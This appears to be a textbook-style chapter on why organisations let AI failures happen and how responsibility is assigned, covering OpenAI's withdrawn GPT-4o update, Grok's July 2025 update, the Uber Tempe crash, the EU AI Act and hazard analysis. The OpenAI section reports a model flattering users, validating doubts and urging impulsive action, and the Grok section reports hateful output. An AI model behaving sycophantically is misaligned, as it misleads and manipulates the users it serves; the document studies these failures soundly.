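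Each of these positions is reasonable by itself, but if everyone takes one of them, nobody checks the translations for bias. The arrangement also separates people from the knowledge they need. A student building software to detect cancer did not know how the X-ray machines worked, so he could not judge the limits of his data. A researcher who talked to customers would have been well placed to fill in his company's ethics assessment, but software engineers usually did that. Other teams gave the task to contractors because the permanent staff considered it paperwork.

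Growth made it harder for companies to know what their clients were doing. One interviewee knew all his current clients and was confident that none did anything harmful, but he did not expect to be able to say the same once he had 10,000.

The module an engineer works on can also shape which ethical questions they ask. A researcher who worked on military AI worried about measurable bias in the weapons, but much less about how his customers would choose targets. Nearly half the interviewees mentioned privacy law or similar rules, which give engineers a defined task. This fits the earlier finding that research concentrates on problems with clear boundaries and legal backing.

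Widder and Nafus also found exceptions, which suggest that modular work discourages responsibility without ruling it out. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a program for detecting faces into one for identifying people. In another case, a client asked for help with "object tracking" in a garment factory. An engineer looking through the client's videos saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would count their breaks as idle time. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. Under a stricter division of work, she might not have seen the videos.

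The three studies cover 74 people, few of them chosen at random, and none of the researchers measured whether the obstacles led to harm. Kroll and colleagues cite this kind of research to support their lessons. It shows that conditions such as confused roles and tight deadlines exist outside disasters, but a company can have them for years without harming anyone.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

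In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the mistake in more detail than companies usually give about their own errors.

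OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

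Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and clicks have the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, although the scores on each signal have not changed.

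Before the launch, OpenAI had the following evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy before release | None |

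OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But nobody had turned that principle into a test that a new version had to pass. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and the users in this case were not malicious.

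OpenAI then had to weigh the good test results against the testers' unease. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". It did not say in its account who made the decision.

The New York Times later investigated, interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In the investigation, carried by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that it felt off. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that management approved the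 release despite the team's warning, to prioritise engagement.

The accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned about sycophancy. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag it and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to The Decoder, the team found the model too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Overruling a specific warning would be harder to excuse than overruling vague unease, which a manager could do in good faith. On either account, the testers had no power to stop the launch, and the figures supporting it included how much people used the product.

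The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The quick response limited the damage, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

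OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new versions early, and announce even small updates.

Defenders of either approach to responsible AI can cite this case as support. On the model-level view, the cause was a badly balanced set of reward signals, and a good test for sycophancy would have exposed it, so OpenAI's existing launch process might have worked. On the system-level view, a company will always lack a test for some problem, so it needs to listen to people who notice what the tests miss. OpenAI adopted both remedies, which seems right, because a new test can catch sycophancy next time but would not help with a problem that nobody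 has thought to measure.

### The Grok update of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, users shared examples of antisemitic language, violent hate speech and praise for Hitler from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Stanford HAI reports that this happened shortly after an update relaxed Grok's safety filters to make its answers more provocative. xAI removed the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

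OpenAI had not intended to make its model more sycophantic, while xAI, on this account, had weakened its safeguards on purpose. xAI described the incident as a failure of content controls, and critics replied that xAI had made the harm predictable by choosing to loosen them. If the critics are right, another model test would not have helped unless xAI had been willing to act on the result. Stanford HAI does not describe how xAI tested the update or whether any employee objected, so we can learn less from this case than from OpenAI's about how people pass on warnings inside a company.

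### What companies say about themselves

Interviews and single cases cannot show how common such problems are. The broadest figures come from a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consulting firm McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents, none of whom were in China, were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment.

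The survey rates the maturity of an organisation's responsible AI practices from 1, where it has developed the basics, to 4, where it runs a comprehensive programme. At level 2, it is still working the practices into its operations. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. Companies in the Asia-Pacific region averaged 2.5, and those in North America 2.2. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%.

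Most companies now put someone in charge of AI governance, but who that is varies. Information security has the main responsibility at 21% of companies, risk and compliance at 19%, and specialised AI governance staff at 17%, up from 14%. The share of companies where no department is responsible fell from 9% to 5%. The choice probably affects which risks get attention, since a security department is more likely to look for intruders than for unfair refusals.

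Respondents also named the main obstacles to responsible AI:

| Obstacle | Previous survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% |
| Limited staff or money | 45% | 48% |
| Uncertainty about regulation | 40% | 41% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% |
| Resistance within the organisation | 22% | 26% |
| Lack of support from executives | 16% | 14% |

Rakova's interviewees put much more emphasis on incentives and decisions made above them. People who run a company's AI governance may be less likely than a volunteer to report that executives are the obstacle, which may partly explain the difference. Companies have also changed since 2019, which may be another reason.

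The improvement in maturity is uncertain because the later average comes from a different and smaller group than the earlier survey, which McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes as covering more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. McKinsey has also added a fifth part to its rating, on AI agents.

McKinsey found that organisations score highest, averaging 2.6, when specialised AI governance staff or an internal audit or ethics team is in charge. Those with no clear owner average 1.8. This gap may overstate the benefit of clear responsibility, because governance is part of the score and a company may gain points simply by appointing someone. Companies that take the subject seriously may also be more likely both to appoint someone and to score well.

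The score does not measure harm either. In both surveys, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, which in the latest one is only about 40 organisations. Among those reporting incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. More incidents could mean worse practices, wider use of AI or better detection.

### Explaining failures after the fact

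A sceptic can object that organisational explanations fit any failure. Every large company has deadlines, ambitious managers and at least one worried employee, so investigators who look for these after an accident will find them. If the same company had succeeded, observers might have praised its speed and decisiveness. The six lessons also overlap, which makes it easier to fit them to any accident. Kroll and colleagues, for example, use Chernobyl to illustrate three of them.

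The Challenger engineers gave their warnings before the launch, and Silicon Valley Bank ran its stress test years before it collapsed, so nobody invented these facts in hindsight. But the cases come from a list of disasters, which leaves out warnings about disasters that never happened.

Testers' unease about a release helps predict failure only if they are uneasy less often about releases that go well. Suppose a company makes 100 releases, five go badly, and testers had doubts about four of those five. If they also doubted 19 of the 95 successful releases, then four of the 23 releases they doubted went badly, or 17%, compared with one of the other 77. But if they doubted 76 of the successful releases, the failure rate would be 5% with or without a warning, and managers who ignored the warnings would have lost no useful information. OpenAI had made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o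 in about a year. To judge how bad its decision was, we would want to know what the testers thought of the other four.

Researchers can test an organisational explanation by measuring conditions before the outcome is known, in organisations that succeed as well as those that fail. They could record whether safety reviewers can block a release, how much testing time a team lost to its deadline, and how many concerns reached the person in charge, and compare how many releases each company had to withdraw. If companies with rushed tests and powerless reviewers did no worse over several years, that would be evidence against the lessons about rush and incentives.

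The number of incidents that a company reports about itself is a poor outcome measure, because a company that punishes bad news will report few and could look safer than an honest competitor. Withdrawn releases, customer complaints and outside audits are harder to hide. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that even these measures are limited, because an accident proves that a system was unsafe but a year without accidents does not prove that it was safe.

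Researchers can also test some claims with experiments. Psychologists have assigned one group member to argue against the majority, and found little effect when the others knew the disagreement was only a role. The claim about modular work would be just as easy to test. A company could show a random half of its engineers how customers use their software, then compare how many problems each half reports.

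OpenAI's new launch rule could also be used to test its testers' judgement, though imperfectly. If the company withholds every version that its testers dislike, nobody will learn how those versions would have behaved, just as a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Testers could still rate every version before its release, on a fixed scale and without seeing the A/B results. The company could then check whether the released versions with the lowest ratings were the ones it later had to correct.

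## Who is responsible when many people and firms are involved

Companies could prevent some failures by listening to their testers. When a failure happens anyway, people ask who is responsible, and they may mean any of five things.

| Sense | Question | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | Did something they did, or failed to do, contribute to it? | A clerk types an income wrongly, and the tool refuses a sound applicant |
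| Being blameworthy | Could they have known and done better? | The clerk skipped a check to leave early |
| Having a duty to prevent it | Was it their job to stop this? | The data manager was supposed to catch typing errors |
| Being answerable | Must they explain it to someone who can judge the explanation? | The lending director has to reply to the applicant's complaint |
| Being liable in law | Can a court punish them or make them pay? | The lender owes compensation |

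Each of these can fall on a different person. If the form had a misleading label, the clerk caused the refusal but was not to blame for it. Sileno, Boer and colleagues, in *Like Circles in the Water*, name three abilities that matter when people judge an agent: controlling its own behaviour, foreseeing the results and assessing them against a set of values. Nobody has any of these abilities completely, so blame comes in degrees. They also point out that assigning responsibility helps people find and repair the part that failed.

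### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and video. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

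| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision but suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer away |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. They expected the operator to deal with real emergencies during that second, but the software did not signal to the operator when the delay began. When the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

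Many things caused the death, in the sense that it might not have happened without them. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, according to Volvo's simulations, but Uber had switched it off to avoid radar interference. Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. The landscaping may also have contributed, since a brick pattern on the central strip looked like a footpath, and the city later replaced it with rocks.

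Being on this list is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Phone records show that Vasquez's account was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. She looked down for nearly a third of the trip, and Uber prohibited operators from using phones. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers disputed part of this, saying that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

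Uber could have foreseen the danger too. The NTSB describes long lapses of attention as a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, yet the software could not account for this. In autumn 2017 Uber also stopped putting a second employee in each car, which let it run more cars.

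The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight among the contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign fault, so these labels do not rank the parties by blame. A probable cause may be the last point at which the crash could have been prevented.

The most junior person involved had the clearest duties. Vasquez had to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. The Uber division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations also managed safety. Arizona didn't require a safety review before a company tested self-driving cars on public roads.

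Vasquez had to answer to investigators and eventually to a court. Uber gave the NTSB its data and faced public criticism, but it settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. Fortune (2018) noted that the settlement ruled out a civil trial that might have set a precedent on liability. A year later, an Arizona prosecutor concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Jones Day (2019), a law firm, reports that the prosecutor's office gave no further explanation. The office had taken over the case from the local county, which had once run a safety campaign with Uber.

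Only Vasquez received a criminal sentence. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame for leaving her without a second employee. No court decided whether Uber was liable, and the settlement did not establish that it was. If the family had sued, American law would have stopped them from using the NTSB's report as evidence.

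### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each individual by what they did and knew. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the person knew and controlled. He also rejected blaming everyone equally, because that treats an official who objected like one who pushed the decision through.

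A simple causal test of whether each person made a difference can clear everyone involved. Suppose a firm releases its loan tool unless at least two of its three reviewers object. All three notice a serious fault but keep quiet. One objection would not have stopped the release, so each can truthfully say they made no difference. Yet each neglected a duty, and any two of them could have stopped the release by objecting. In the Tempe case, the same test identifies too many causes.

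Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She described three further barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and firms claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. Her cases included the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Kroll and colleagues attribute the harm partly to overconfidence in the machine's design, which led operators and regulators to discount early incidents.

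In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Moss and colleagues returned to the four barriers and found that machine learning strengthens them. It involves more people, including those who assemble datasets, write toolkits and train models that others adapt, and many of them never meet. It also makes bugs harder to identify. If a firm advertises a loan tool as 95% accurate, it can tell a wrongly refused applicant that she belongs to the expected 5%. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked her case or why the firm considered 5% acceptable.

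Dividing the work into modules, as most software firms do, makes responsibility harder to trace because each engineer sees only part of the product. But it can sometimes be traced even when many people are involved. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB identified several decisions and the company that made them, though it needed the car's records and its legal powers to do so.

### Whether learning machines leave a responsibility gap

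Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create a deeper problem, which better investigation cannot solve. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. Machines that learn can come to behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control.
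3. Therefore, for some of what these machines do, we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

If the problem of many hands were the only difficulty, an investigator with perfect records could divide responsibility correctly among the people involved. But on Matthias's view, the investigator might find that no one had enough knowledge or control to be held responsible.

The reply is that people can be responsible for a system's behaviour without being able to predict it exactly. Nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. But Uber could predict that people would cross the road outside crosswalks and that unfinished software would misclassify some of them. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this anticipated risk. Several of the failures it identified had little to do with machine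 learning. Engineers had decided to make the software discard an object's history when its classification changed, and Uber had decided to switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and to use a single operator.

Matthias's defenders can reply with a case where everyone was careful. Suppose the software firm tests the loan tool thoroughly, the lender trains its officers well, and the tool still rejects a sound applicant because of a pattern that no reasonable test would have found. Nobody seems to be at fault. This is a real gap in blame, but such gaps also exist without AI, as when a well-tested medicine has a very rare side effect. Someone can still have a duty to investigate, answer the applicant's questions and pay compensation, because these duties don't depend on fault.

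A gap in blame is harder to accept when an organisation helped to create it. A lender that buys a tool nobody can explain, and keeps no record of who approved it, makes its own later ignorance more likely. Excusing the lender because it did not know would reward it for not finding out. It seems fairer to ask what the lender could have known when it chose the tool.

The records a company chooses to keep also affect who gets blamed. Uber's cars had a camera pointing at the operator, so the NTSB could establish where Vasquez was looking almost to the second. Uber said its managers occasionally checked such videos, but it had kept records of these checks only when they found a violation, so it could not document how often they looked. The evidence about the operator was therefore far better than the evidence about her supervisors. Such a gap may make an operator easier to prosecute than a manager,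 although the prosecutor's silence means nobody can tell whether it mattered here.

### When the operator absorbs the blame

"Moral crumple zone" is Elish's term for an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. Her 2019 article of that name discusses the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. During the flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in a confusing situation. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Accounts of the crash emphasised the pilots' mistakes, but Elish points to the automation, which had left them with little practice and then suddenly returned control to them.

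Vasquez only partly fits the description. She was the last safeguard in a system from which several others had been removed, and she alone was prosecuted. But she had more control than the term suggests, since the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Both she and Uber were at fault, so if the outcome was unfair, it was because she bore too much of the consequences.

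Concentrating on the operator also makes problems with the wider system easier to miss. If people blame a death on one employee's phone use, they have little reason to ask whether any single person can watch an uneventful road for hours. Kroll and colleagues compare this with the American car industry before Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), when people blamed crashes on reckless drivers and paid less attention to the design of cars. They argue that many current AI safety methods similarly push responsibility onto front-line developers and users.

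### Three proposed remedies

Luciano Floridi proposed "faultless responsibility" in a 2016 article with that title. Some harms come from many small acts that are each morally neutral, such as supplying a dataset or setting a default cut-off. Under Floridi's proposal, everyone whose acts contributed to the harm is fully responsible, whatever they intended, unless they can show a reason to be excused. If everyone knows this in advance, they have a reason to watch the whole network as well as their own part.

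This approach helps where no one did anything clearly wrong, but it cannot show who deserves blame. It also treats a junior data labeller and a chief executive alike until one of them earns an exemption, which may be harder for the labeller. Its financial incentives can weaken as the network grows. Suppose an error will cost €10,000, and any party could prevent it with a €1,000 check. If five parties split the loss equally, each stands to lose €2,000, so the check is worth paying for. With 20 parties, each share falls to €500, and nobody has a financial reason to check.

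Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be responsible, over and above its members. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and have control over which one it takes. Their case rests partly on a puzzle about voting. Suppose a committee's rule is to launch a product only if the data are sound and the staff are trained:

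| Member | Are the data sound? | Are the staff trained? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two conditions and applies its rule, it will launch the product, although two of its three members think it should not. The decision comes from the committee's procedure, so adding up each member's share of the blame may miss something that the committee got wrong as a body.

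Uber's test division seems to meet all three conditions. Its choice between one operator and two put lives at risk, and the company had evidence that operators used their phones. Its changes after the crash, most of which it could have made before anyone died, show how much control it had. It restored the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and cut the top test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour.

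Treating the company as an agent would have drawn attention to these choices, which no court examined. But nobody can imprison a company, and a fine falls partly on shareholders and employees who had no say. Managers may also avoid blame by attributing their own decisions to the company. When several firms contribute to a harm, no single one may have made the decision, so the problem of many hands recurs among firms.

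Zoe Porter and colleagues take a more practical approach in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023). They break down the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" by asking who the actor is, what the occurrence is, and which sense of "responsible" applies (role, causal, legal or moral). A company can use this before anything goes wrong to write down who must prevent each foreseeable problem. Uber would have had to name someone to make sure that a single operator stayed attentive, and a missing name would have been a warning that no one had that job.

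Assigning roles in advance cannot cover problems that nobody has imagined, and it does not compensate anyone. It can also create a moral crumple zone. Uber had assigned Vasquez a precise duty, which made it easy to say afterwards that she had failed. A role is a fair basis for blame only if the person has the time, information and authority to perform it. Companies can check this before relying on operators, for example by testing how long they stay attentive.

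### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The EU's AI Act assigns legal duties in advance. It has separate rules for the company that makes a general-purpose model, the provider that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer that uses the system. Suppose the software firm builds its loan tool on another company's language model. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use, so the tool would fall under the stricter rules.

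| Party | Loan example | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that trained the language model | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The software firm | Manage risks, check the data, keep technical records, and build in logging and human oversight | From 2 December 2027 |
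| Deployer of a high-risk system | The lender | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | From 2 December 2027 |

Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that could spread through many products. For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

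The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these high-risk dates, partly because the technical standards that providers need were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards.

The delay has a lasting effect because the high-risk rules will apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A loan tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

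A company's role can also change. Under Article 25 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, a lender takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the high-risk tool or substantially modifies it. The original provider must still cooperate and share the necessary information. Firms that supply components must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access they will give. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching these duties to cooperate. Lenders need this cooperation because they cannot investigate a bad score if the software firm will not explain how the tool works.

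Real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's categories, according to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026). Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuners, who train an existing model further, and integrators, who build it into a product, from the original developer and the deployer. In the loan example, one firm might adapt the language model, another connect it to credit records and a third sell the result. The Act gives these firms a starting point, but they have to settle many of the details in their contracts.

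One of the 2026 amendments applies the same ban differently to providers and deployers. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or if people could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with its system and it has not taken reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose, so producing such an image by accident is not enough.

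This division is based on what each party can control. The provider can add safeguards for all users but cannot know each user's intentions, while the deployer knows its own purpose but may not be able to inspect the model. The division also keeps either party from using the other's conduct as an excuse.

Even full compliance with the AI Act would not settle every question of responsibility. The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer, which makes a lender, for example, answerable to a loan applicant. But when an authority fines a firm for violating the Act, the money does not go to the person the firm harmed.

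### Who has to pay when a product causes injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers compensation for some of these harms. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. Under the 1985 law it replaces, people disputed whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly defines software as a product, whether a firm sells it separately or as a component.

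An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. Suppose a care-home robot breaks a resident's arm because its vision software, made by another company, is defective and misjudges a distance. The resident can claim the full amount from either the robot's manufacturer or the software company. Whichever pays can then try to recover some of the money from the other.

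This is close to Floridi's idea of responsibility without fault, but it reduces the problem of dilution. In the earlier example, each liable company could have to pay the whole €10,000, however many others contributed. The resident also does not have to work out how much each company contributed, which she could hardly do without their internal records. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

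The directive addresses part of Matthias's worry about unpredictable machines. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A company may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may limit this defence, so a claim could succeed in one country and fail in another.

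The directive limits compensation to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It does not cover property or data that people use only for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves give anyone a claim. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable.

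The loan applicant therefore gains little from the directive, because a wrongful refusal costs her money but does not injure her. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to claim for harm caused by fault in developing or using AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or national rules on negligence. In a negligence claim, she may still have to show which of several firms was at fault.

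## Finding hazards and measuring harm across a whole system

Compensation comes only after something has gone wrong, and the loan applicant may never receive any. To prevent harm, an organisation must work out in advance how its system could cause it. Safety engineers distinguish harm, an adverse effect that people experience, from a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. If a loan form stores monthly income in the field for annual income, the hazard exists from the day the form goes live, and the harm begins when the lender first wrongly refuses an applicant because of it.

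### From a measurement to a harm

Besides counting 791 measures of ethical principles, Rismani and colleagues asked how each measure relates to a harm. They describe a chain that starts with one part of the system and ends with someone's experience:

| Link | Meaning | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The part of the system under examination | The tool's recommendations |
| Attribute | An observable property of that part | How approvals are spread between men and women |
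| Measure | A number that stands for the attribute | Women's approval rate divided by men's |
| Criterion | The limit of what is acceptable | At least 80% |
| Hazard | A condition in which the attribute is outside its limits | Women systematically get fewer loans |
| Harm | What people experience as a result | A woman who would have repaid cannot open her shop |

A measure can't be used to identify a problem without a criterion for judging the result. A ratio of 74%, for example, is neither good nor bad until someone decides how low is too low. Only 213 of the 791 measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion, and few of the papers that stated one discussed where the limit should be. Most of the criteria concerned fairness and required equality between groups, which real systems rarely achieve exactly. Others were too vague to apply. One was that good explanations should be sparse, with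 no limit given for the number of facts.

Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced. For example, the HONEST score is the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. A high score indicates a hazard, but it does not show whether anyone read those sentences or how they felt. Only a few papers, all on energy use and emissions, discussed how to use their measures for long-term monitoring.

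The measures may still predict harm. Most of the papers set out to propose new measures, so there was little reason to follow users for months. Such tracing is possible, and the study of the American hospital tool came close to showing this by linking patients' scores to their illnesses and to who received extra care.

### Hazard analysis in four steps

Analysts can also start with the harm and work back to its possible causes. The best-known method of this kind is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed with John Thomas at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), goes through a system part by part and estimates how likely each part is to fail. STPA looks for inadequate control instead, so it can find dangers in a system whose parts all work as designed. The manual by Leveson and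 Thomas (2018), *STPA Handbook*, sets out four steps:

1. **Define the losses.** A loss is damage to something that people value, such as a life, money or privacy. Analysts then list the hazards that could lead to each loss and decide which parts of the world belong to the system.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. It issues control actions and receives feedback, and it relies on a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls.
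3. **List the unsafe control actions.** For each action, analysts ask what would happen if the controller failed to take it, took it when it was unsafe, took it too early or too late, or stopped too soon or carried on too long.
4. **Find the causes.** Analysts ask why a controller might act unsafely. According to *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, accidents often occur when the process model is wrong. Missing feedback is another common cause.

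Analysts use the results to write safety constraints, which are rules the system must never break. They can trace each constraint back to the hazard and the loss that justify it.

### A tool that ranks benefit claims

Suppose a city's benefits office receives 2,000 claims a week. A tool scores each claim from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to contain an error. If the score is above 70, the office withholds payment until an inspector has checked the claim. Every morning the tool sorts the waiting claims by score, and the inspectors start with the highest.

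The analysts begin with three losses: eligible people go without money for food and rent, the city pays benefits to people who are not entitled to them, and the office treats one group worse than another. One hazard that could lead to the first loss is that the office withholds an eligible person's payment for more than 14 days.

Next, they draw the control structure, which fits in a table for a system this small:

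| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets the number of inspectors and their weekly target | Inspections completed, and how long those claims waited |
| Data team | Trains the tool and sets the cut-off | What inspectors found |
| Tool | Sorts the waiting claims | Facts about each claim |
| Inspector | Approves or rejects a claim | The claimant's documents |

In the third step, they consider each action in turn. An inspector's approval can be unsafe if it goes to a claim with a false address, if it never comes because the claimant's proof went to another department, or if it comes too late. The fourth possibility, an action that lasts too long, fits withholding payment better than approval, since the payment system might keep withholding money after an inspector has approved the claim.

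The analysts then ask how an approval could come more than 14 days late. Suppose men and women each make 1,000 claims a week, of which 900 are sound and 100 contain errors. In each group, the tool flags 27 sound claims and 33 faulty ones. Men and women have the same flag rate, the same error rates and the same precision, so the tool passes all three fairness metrics from the earlier loan example.

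The tool flags 120 claims a week, but the inspectors can check only 100, so they leave the 20 with the lowest scores. If scores are spread in the same way every week, the next week brings 100 new claims that rank above all the old ones, and the inspectors never reach the claims they left. After ten weeks, 200 claims are waiting. If 12 of the 20 left over each week are sound, six from men and six from women, the office is withholding money from 120 eligible people, some of whom have waited ten weeks. Even a comparison of waiting times between men and women would find no difference.

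In the fourth step, the analysts find several causes. The manager thinks a check takes about three days, because her report averages only completed inspections and leaves out the stuck claims. Nobody receives a list of the oldest waiting claims. The data team designed the sorting when the office still paid people during a check, and nobody told them the policy had changed. The inspectors meet their target of 100 checks every week.

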